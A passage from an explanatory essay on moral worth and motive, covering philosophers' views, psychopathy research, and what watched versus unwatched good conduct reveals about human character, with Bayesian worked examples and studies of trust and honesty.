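| Kant | No moral worth | No moral worth, though he may deserve encouragement | Moral worth only if duty moves her, not the wish to avoid guilt | No moral worth if only sympathy moves him |
| Arpaly and Markovits | No moral worth | No moral worth | Moral worth only if she responds to what makes keeping it wrong | Moral worth |
| Aristotle | Not virtuous | Not virtuous | Self-controlled at best, if she wants the money | Virtuous, if he acts gladly and from a settled character |
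| Mill | Right act, poor sign of character | Right act, mixed sign | Right act, good sign | Right act, good sign |

On all the views, Anna did the right thing but deserves little credit for it. They differ most on Dan, whom Kant judges the same as Ben. This is hard to believe, since Ben would lose interest in the owner if nobody were there to admire him. Kant's worry about sympathy still has some force, because Dan might keep the money if the owner were a billionaire who would never miss €100. He would then be ignoring the reason for returning it if that reason is the owner's right to his property, but not if it is the owner's need. Arpaly accepts that a complete theory of moral worth requires a theory of what makes acts right.

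Ben could also be trying to impress himself. Arpaly discusses Flaubert's Emma Bovary, who sews for the poor and feeds tramps after a love affair ends and she falls ill. She loses interest when her next lover appears. She seems to love the romantic idea of being good. If people return wallets mostly to protect their self-image, as defenders of the fourth position suggest, much everyday honesty may deserve less credit than it gets.

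Clara's case is difficult because she may be acting to avoid guilt, or her guilt may be a by-product of her moral concern. Arpaly regards distress at the thought of doing wrong as one sign that a person cares about morality. Mill went further and described conscience as a pain people feel when they violate their duty, so he had no reason to rank Clara below other conscientious people. The test is whether Clara would settle for an easier way to escape the guilt, as the restaurant customer could by confessing to a priest instead of returning the money.

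### A conscience that began with punishment

Suppose Clara feels guilty about stealing because her parents punished her for it. A critic might argue that her honesty should be credited to her parents, because they put the motive into her by force, she never chose it, and she is still obeying them.

This argument would deny moral credit to everyone, because nobody chooses their first motives. Dan may care about other people because he inherited a warm temperament or because his mother explained how his acts affected them, and he chose neither. Some ordinary concern for others may also begin with a kind of punishment. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, the neuroscientist James Blair suggests that a child who hits someone finds the victim's distress unpleasant, and that this acts as a punishment that teaches him hitting is bad. If motives learned through punishment were not a person's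 own, a child who learned kindness this way would not count as kind.

The argument also rests on a confusion between where a motive came from and how it works now. A man whose teacher hit pupils for wrong answers may still understand why seven eights are 56. Likewise, Clara may have been motivated by fear at first and respond to reasons now. If her unease disappears when she learns that the owner threw the wallet away on purpose, she is responding to the facts about the owner. If she still feels that she will get into trouble, her parents' training is probably still affecting her. Aristotle thought that children have to practise just acts before they understand them, and that laws should help to form their habits, but he did not think that this prevented them from becoming just.

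The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that if a person fully identifies with the motives she acts on, it doesn't matter what caused them. Philosophers who think a motive's history matters reply with cases of manipulation. In one by Alfred Mele, Ann has become a devoted scholar through years of her own choices, while Beth has other interests. Their dean has experts secretly brainwash Beth until her values match Ann's. Beth now endorses her new values as fully as Ann endorses hers, but they hardly seem to be Beth's own.

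In 1991 John Christman, another American philosopher, proposed a test that takes this history into account. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided she could think clearly about it. Beth would presumably have resisted. Clara might accept the time-outs and explanations that taught her not to steal, but reject beatings that left her too frightened to question anything.

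Christman's test counts against only some punishment. It also leaves a difficulty about adults who hate how they were brought up but are glad of what they learned. A woman can wish that her father had never hit her and still value honesty because she has seen what dishonesty does to people. It would be strange to say that her honesty is not her own. The critic's argument seems strongest when punishment has damaged a person's ability to reconsider her values, and much weaker when she was merely punished before she came to hold them.

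Moral credit may not require full ownership of a motive. Huck deserves praise for helping Jim, although he rejects the motive that leads him to do it. Arpaly imagines a teacher who reads a novel and suddenly begins to care deeply about his students. She thinks his concern, if real, is worth as much as Steve's, even though it is new. By the same reasoning, a brainwashed woman who now truly cares about other people might deserve credit for helping them, even though whoever changed her values without her consent wronged her.

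### When more than one motive would have been enough

People often act for several reasons at once, and someone might argue that a selfish motive cancels the credit for a good one. To test this, suppose a person finds a wallet. The temptation to keep the money has a strength of 50, and she returns the wallet if her motives for doing so add up to more than 50.

| Concern for the owner | Fear of the camera | What would have been enough alone |
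|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | Either motive |
| 60 | 20 | Concern |
| 20 | 60 | Fear |
| 30 | 30 | Neither motive |

The person in the top row seems to deserve credit, because she would have cared just as much and returned the wallet without the camera. If fear always cancelled credit, a council could take moral credit away from its honest residents by installing cameras that frightened them a little.

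In 1979 the philosopher Richard Henson suggested that Kant could accept something like this. According to Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Henson thought that an act has moral worth if the motive of duty would have been enough by itself to produce it. *About the Groundwork* describes this as a popular reply in the 1980s and 1990s to complaints that Kant left no room for helpful feelings. If concern can replace duty in Henson's test, the people in the top two rows earn credit.

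However, a motive that would have been enough on its own may have played no part in the act. Suppose a woman sees the camera, panics and hands in the wallet only out of fear, without a thought for the owner. Without the camera, she would have thought of him and handed it in anyway. Her concern for him reflects well on her character, but it doesn't earn her credit for this act. The camera drivers in the previous section who had cared about children but now slowed down only to avoid a fine were worse off still, because they no longer had that concern at all.

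Herman objected to Henson that duty might be strong enough today and still lose tomorrow, when self-interest conflicts with it. She proposed asking which motive the person actually acts on. According to Ferguson, Noa Latham replied that we cannot make sense of someone who has several motives for an act but is moved by only one. Everyday life suggests that we can. A man who is bored at a party may leave only because his babysitter has rung, even though boredom also gave him a reason to go. Finding out which motive moved him is hard, and he may not always know himself.

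Suppose someone returns a lost wallet out of both concern for its owner and fear of a camera, and neither motive would have been enough alone. In *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions*, Chan (2025) argues that even an act like this can have moral worth. He weighs the total goodness of a person's motives against their total badness, both of which depend on what each motive aims at and how strong it is. On this view, a wish to humiliate the owner would count against her. Fear of a camera seems neither good nor bad in itself, so it might not reduce the credit she gets for her concern.

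A sanction can help someone do what she already half wanted to do, as a degree requirement does in Arpaly's example of a calculus student. The student has always wanted to study calculus but doubts her ability, and she enrols only because her degree requires her to choose from a few courses that include it. Her professor would still be unfair to treat her like a student who did not want to be there.

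### Knowing the rules without caring about them

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and little guilt or empathy. If psychopaths know what is right but are not moved by it, then moral knowledge does not guarantee moral motivation. A psychopath might return a wallet because he has learned that people trust those who do. The act would be right, but he would deserve no more credit than Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business.

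Blair's research suggested that psychopaths might lack moral knowledge as well as moral motivation. In 1995 he reported interviews with ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He asked whether various acts would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them, the question Turiel had used with children. The psychopaths did not reliably distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, and they were less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's suffering.

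*Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes an oddity in the results. If psychopaths regarded the rule against hitting as a convention, they should have said hitting was fine once somebody allowed it. Instead, they tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even if someone allowed it. Blair thought they were trying to seem reformed so that they would be released sooner. Alternatively, they may have seen all the rules as moral.

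To make such posing harder, Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) reports that prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

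Levy objects that Aharoni's team in effect asked the offenders what most people think, whereas Blair had asked what offenders themselves thought. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without condemning them herself. Telling the prisoners that half the acts belonged in each group also made the task easier. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers, and those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse. Levy infers that many psychopaths know how other people use the word "wrong" but don't believe that some of these acts are wrong.

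Research on people outside prison suggests that both knowledge and motivation matter. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an act acceptable, while others said whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, students with more of these traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice one person to save others, but no more likely to call it acceptable. The choices were hypothetical, and few participants in either study are likely to have been clinical psychopaths.

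Enforcement may be a poor substitute for conscience in people with psychopathy. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* reports that they have severe difficulty learning from unpleasant consequences, so the people who most need the threat of punishment may be among the worst at learning from it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a lack of moral concern makes psychopaths more or less blameworthy. Arpaly considers deep indifference to moral reasons, such as that of someone who kills for profit, among the worst attitudes a person can have. Levy thinks psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders. He argues that they have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, and so don't grasp what it is to be a person with a life to lead. On this account, a psychopath who hurts someone can intend only the kind of harm that an ordinary person intends in hurting an animal.

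## How much watched and unwatched conduct reveals about character

When someone returns a lost wallet, the owner usually can't tell whether she did it because she noticed a camera or because she cares about him. Her reason may matter if he is thinking of hiring her, because someone who returned it only because of the camera would probably keep a wallet she found on an empty street.

A good act is strong evidence of a good motive only if people without that motive would be unlikely to do it. The more effectively surveillance gets such people to behave well, the less an observer learns about motives from the good conduct he sees.

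### A worked example

Suppose 30% of a company's employees always follow the rules. The other 70% follow them 85% of the time when they know someone is watching, but only 10% of the time when they think nobody is. A manager has just hired Maria and doesn't know which group she belongs to. If he sees her follow the rules n times while she knows he is watching, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she always follows them:

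P = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85ⁿ).

P is about 49% after five watched good acts and about 81% after a single unwatched one, for which 0.10 replaces 0.85ⁿ. The last column of the table adds the chance that an employee from the second group will behave well.

| What the manager has seen | Probability that Maria always follows the rules | Probability that she will follow them next time nobody is watching |
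|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 37% |
| One watched good act | 34% | 40% |
| Five watched good acts | 49% | 54% |
| One unwatched good act | 81% | 83% |
| Five watched good acts and one unwatched | 91% | 92% |

About 14 watched good acts would raise the manager's confidence as much as one unwatched good act. If surveillance made everyone comply, he would learn nothing however long he watched. If the second group complied only half the time under surveillance, five watched good acts would raise the probability to 93%.

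The manager has to find out what Maria did when she thought nobody would find out, which is difficult. He could leave a wallet on the stairs and hide a camera, but she may suspect a test. If half of the second group would hand the wallet in because they suspected one, seeing Maria hand it in raises the probability only to 46%.

The example also makes bad conduct too easy to interpret. Nobody in the first group ever breaks a rule, so a single lapse would prove that Maria belongs to the second. But real people who care about honesty sometimes give in to temptation, so a lapse should be strong evidence against her, not proof.

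### The supervisor's problem

In 1958 the psychologist Lloyd Strickland asked people to supervise two workers, who were in fact fictitious. He had each supervisor check one worker much more often than the other, then told them that both had done about equally well. The supervisors trusted the worker they had checked less often more than the other. When they could choose whom to check next, they tended to keep checking the worker they trusted less. Arie Kruglanski found the same difference in trust in 1970.

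The supervisors had some reason for this preference. Suppose two of the manager's employees each complete five tasks properly, and he watches one of them on all five and the other on only four. By the figures above, there is a 49% chance that the first always follows the rules and an 89% chance that the second does. The second figure is higher because that employee did one task properly when he could have shirked.

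But the manager would be wrong to think badly of the first employee, because his record has raised the probability from 30% to 49%. If the manager trusts him less and therefore keeps watching him, the employee will need a perfect record on about 18 watched tasks to reach 89%. Strickland's supervisors had not chosen whom to watch at first, so the extra checks did not show that the worker needed them. Similarly, the groups studied by Mulder and her colleagues supported a sanction that had made them pessimistic about one another.

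### Trusting someone who behaves well when watched

A different kind of experiment seems to show the opposite, that people trust others too much after seeing them behave well while being watched. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, had pairs of students play at least ten rounds of a game. In each round, the first player had five points and could pass some to the second. The experimenters quadrupled whatever was passed, and the second player decided how much to return. The first player learned the amount returned during the game in only some rounds, and learned the rest after the experiment ended.

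In one version, both players knew in advance which rounds the first player would see. Second players returned more than they had received in 88% of the watched rounds and 35% of the unwatched ones. Of the 42 whose conduct the researchers could compare, 30 cooperated more when watched, and only six always cooperated. First players still passed points in 94% of the watched rounds and 83% of the unwatched ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They made a good profit in watched rounds and, on average, none in unwatched ones.

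First players were more cautious in two later experiments in Singapore, where they had to pass either $6 or nothing. The experimenters tripled the money, and the second player either split the $18 equally or kept it all. In the first of these experiments, first players passed the money in about three-quarters of the watched rounds and just over half of the unwatched rounds. They were still too trusting in the unwatched rounds, where second players split the money only 23% of the time and first players who passed $6 lost about half of it on average.

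Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether first players knew the risk and passed money anyway to keep their partner's goodwill. They paid some first players 50 cents for each correct guess about what the partner would do. In unwatched rounds, 45% of the guesses were wrong, and most of those were too optimistic. Showing first players what had happened in other pairs, including in unwatched rounds, did not make them more careful.

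The researchers conclude that people mistake compliance for trustworthiness. In the Singapore experiments, each good act a first player saw made her about four percentage points more likely to pass money in an unwatched round. Some increase is reasonable, however, because a watched good act is some evidence of honesty, though weak. In a final study, students who only imagined playing estimated a 41% chance that an unwatched partner would return the money, and 49% after imagining three watched good acts. The example of Maria would justify a slightly larger rise, from 37% to 47%. The players' costlier mistake seems to be expecting too much honesty from unwatched partners in the first place.

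Goodwill may still explain part of the trust. To profit, first players needed their partners to split the money at least two-thirds of the time, and the students who imagined playing did not expect that even after three good acts. About half of real players passed the money anyway. Since second players always found out whether their partner had trusted them, refusing to pass money in an unwatched round could have spoiled the next watched one.

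These results are compatible with Strickland's. His supervisors compared two workers and knew both workers' output, so they had evidence about the work they had not watched. First players in the trust game had one partner and no such evidence until the end. A good act should raise trust a little when it is watched, as in the game, and much more when it is unwatched, as with the worker Strickland's supervisors rarely checked. In 2002 Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that cooperation under a binding contract did little to build trust, because people attributed it to the contract. This is also to be expected, since anyone would have complied.

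### Suspicion of good deeds

Observers treat other incentives much as they treat surveillance. If a helper gains money or praise, they often suspect he helped for that reason. In 2014 George Newman and Daylian Cain asked people about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. People thought the man was less moral if he volunteered at the shelter, even though only the shelter work helped people in need. Psychologists call this effect tainted altruism, and a preregistered replication in 2022 also found it.

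Newman and Cain think people compare the man at the shelter with someone who volunteers there out of kindness, and he falls short. They don't think to compare the man at the coffee shop with anyone so generous. As evidence of character, the two cases look much the same, because both men were willing to work for nothing to impress someone. Perhaps the man at the shelter seems worse because he is pretending to care about homeless people. If he isn't pretending, it is hard to see why doing some good should count against him.

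People may also be too quick to see self-interest. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that students greatly overestimated how much a payment would affect other students' willingness to give blood. The example of Maria shows how such a belief affects trust. If her manager thinks that only 10% of employees always follow the rules, he should be only 20% sure that she is one of them after seeing five watched good acts, and only 53% sure after seeing a single unwatched one. Suspicion also varies between cultures. Americans tend to infer a selfish motive when a helper's reputation benefits, while a study in Japan found that people there did not.

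An act can reveal a lot about someone's character without being especially wrong. In a 2011 study, David Tannenbaum, Eric Uhlmann and Daniel Diermeier described a man who learned that his girlfriend had cheated on him and beat up either her or her cat. People thought beating the woman was the worse act, but the man who beat the cat had the worse character. They may have thought that many violent men would attack a partner in a rage, but only an unusually cruel one would attack her cat.

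### When motives matter less

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people don't always give much weight to what someone was thinking. They suggest that people make the effort to work out another person's intentions when the answer is worth having. A woman choosing a business partner wants to know whether he cheated his last partner or made a mistake, because only a cheat is likely to cheat again. If she can't choose whom she deals with and mainly wants to deter people from harming her, it may be more efficient to punish the harm and ignore the motive.

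Some laws impose strict liability, which means prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. In some places, for example, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a child commits an offence even if he thought she was an adult, which gives him a reason to check her age. Such rules are common where intentions are hard to prove, or where the penalty is small and the activity is risky.

Blame depends more on intention than praise does. When someone could not control an outcome, people blame him much less for a harm but often still praise him for a benefit. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that this is because unfair blame can provoke retaliation, while undeserved praise carries little risk. In experiments, distracted participants condemned accidental harms more severely than others did, even though they could still tell that the harms were accidents.

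The weight people give to intentions also varies between societies. In a 2016 study by Clark Barrett and his colleagues, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to intentions than people in eight small-scale societies. But the kind of case mattered in every society, so the difference is one of degree. Kupfer and colleagues find that people rely heavily on motives when judging character. A parent choosing a childminder has to consider motives, though a council that only wants drivers to slow down near a school can ignore why they do it.

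### Helping without checking the cost

Observers who can't avoid being seen can still look at how someone reaches a decision. In *How quick decisions illuminate moral character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) found that people thought better of someone who made a moral decision quickly rather than slowly, and worse of someone who made an immoral decision quickly rather than slowly. If a man finds a wallet full of cash and returns it only after long thought, he was presumably tempted to keep it.

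A quick decision reveals less about a person's character if there was no time to deliberate. *Moral character evaluation* (Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum, 2020) argues that observers consider what was probably going through someone's mind when he chose, and that they take time pressure into account. A man who jumps into a river to save a child may not have had time to think about the danger, whereas someone who donates a kidney after an hour of reading about the risks knew what he was risking.

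*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses game theory to explain why people trust those who don't weigh the costs. Suppose Eve and Tom do business every week. Each honest week is worth $5 to Tom, but he loses $100 if Eve cheats him. Cheating would usually gain her $2, but in one week out of ten it would gain her $100. She can check the amount before she decides. If she cheats, Tom will leave, and she will lose future business worth $30.

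If Eve checks, she will cheat whenever she could gain $100, because that is more than the $30 she would lose. Tom can then expect to lose 0.1 × $100 − 0.9 × $5, or $5.50 a week, so he should stop dealing with her as soon as he sees her check. If she never checks, cheating in a given week would gain her only 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $100, or $11.80, on average. That is less than $30, so she stays honest and Tom has a reason to stay. Eve cares only about money, but she does better if Tom can see that she doesn't check.

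Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested whether people help without checking the cost in order to appear trustworthy. One player could pay to help someone, and could check the cost first. A second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The first player was less likely to check the cost when the second would know whether they had. Those who helped without checking were trusted with more money and returned more of it.

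The finding is less secure than it first appeared. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat the work, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), and records it as a failure. Only 54% of the studies in that project replicated, and the effects averaged less than half their original size. However, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* describes five later experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of players. Ignoring the cost to oneself did signal trustworthiness in people who helped a victim, but not in people who punished a cheat. Perhaps people who punish without considering the cost seem hot-tempered rather than principled.

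Even if acting without hesitation is a real signal of character, it has the same weakness as other watched conduct, because people can hide their calculations to manage their reputation. Once everyone knows that hesitation looks bad, a selfish person can learn not to hesitate in public.

### Does one honest act predict another?

The manager's 81% confidence in Maria after one unwatched good act depends on people being very consistent. In that example, one unwatched act by an employee would correlate at 0.73 with another. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested whether honesty is that consistent among nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren.

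Hartshorne and May gave the children many chances to cheat, lie or steal when no one seemed to be watching. In some tests, they secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the papers with an answer key so the children could mark their own work. In others, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is almost impossible to do well without peeking. Children could also exaggerate their results in athletic contests or keep coins that came with a puzzle.

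Few children were honest or dishonest on every test. A child who copied from an answer key once was likely to do it again on a similar test, but this was a poor guide to whether he would steal coins. On average, results from two different kinds of test correlated at only a little over 0.2. If half of the children cheat on each of two tests and the correlation is 0.2, a child who is honest on the first has a 60% chance of being honest on the second, compared with 50% for a child picked at random.

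Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel made a similar argument about personality in general. Philosophers such as John Doris later used this kind of evidence to argue that few people have the broad, stable virtues that Aristotle described. On this view, known as situationism, someone who returns a lost wallet may have a habit of returning wallets but no general honesty that would also stop her from cheating on her taxes.

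Situationists also point to the large effects of minor circumstances. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students to another building, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who were late. This is good evidence that circumstances affect how many people help, but it doesn't show that the students had no stable differences in kindness. The kindest might have been the most likely to stop whether or not they were late. To find out, the researchers would have had to test the same students several times.

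The main reply to the situationists is that a single act is a poor measure of anyone's character. A clever child has little reason to copy answers, and a child who dislikes sport may not care enough to exaggerate his results. Averaging many acts reduces the influence of such accidents. If single tests correlate with one another at r, the average of k tests should correlate with the average of another k tests at

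kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If single tests correlate at 0.2, the combined score on ten tests should correlate with the combined score on another ten at about 0.71. J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley made this argument in 1983, using Hartshorne and May's own tests of helpfulness. Single tests of helpfulness also correlated with one another at about 0.2, but five of them together correlated at 0.61 with children's reputation for helpfulness among their teachers and classmates. Adults show some consistency too. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand found that people who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others, and did so again months later. Willingness to punish selfishness was a separate tendency, which may help to explain why ignoring what they stand to lose is a sign of trustworthiness in people who help but not in people who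 punish.

The reply shows that people differ in their overall honesty, but it doesn't make single acts easy to predict. With r at 0.2, the average of ten tests would correlate with an eleventh at only about 0.38, and even an endless series of tests could not raise this above about 0.45. A manager who had secretly tested all his employees in many situations could therefore predict fairly well which ones would be more honest over the coming year, but he would know much less about whether a particular employee would take money from an unlocked till tonight.
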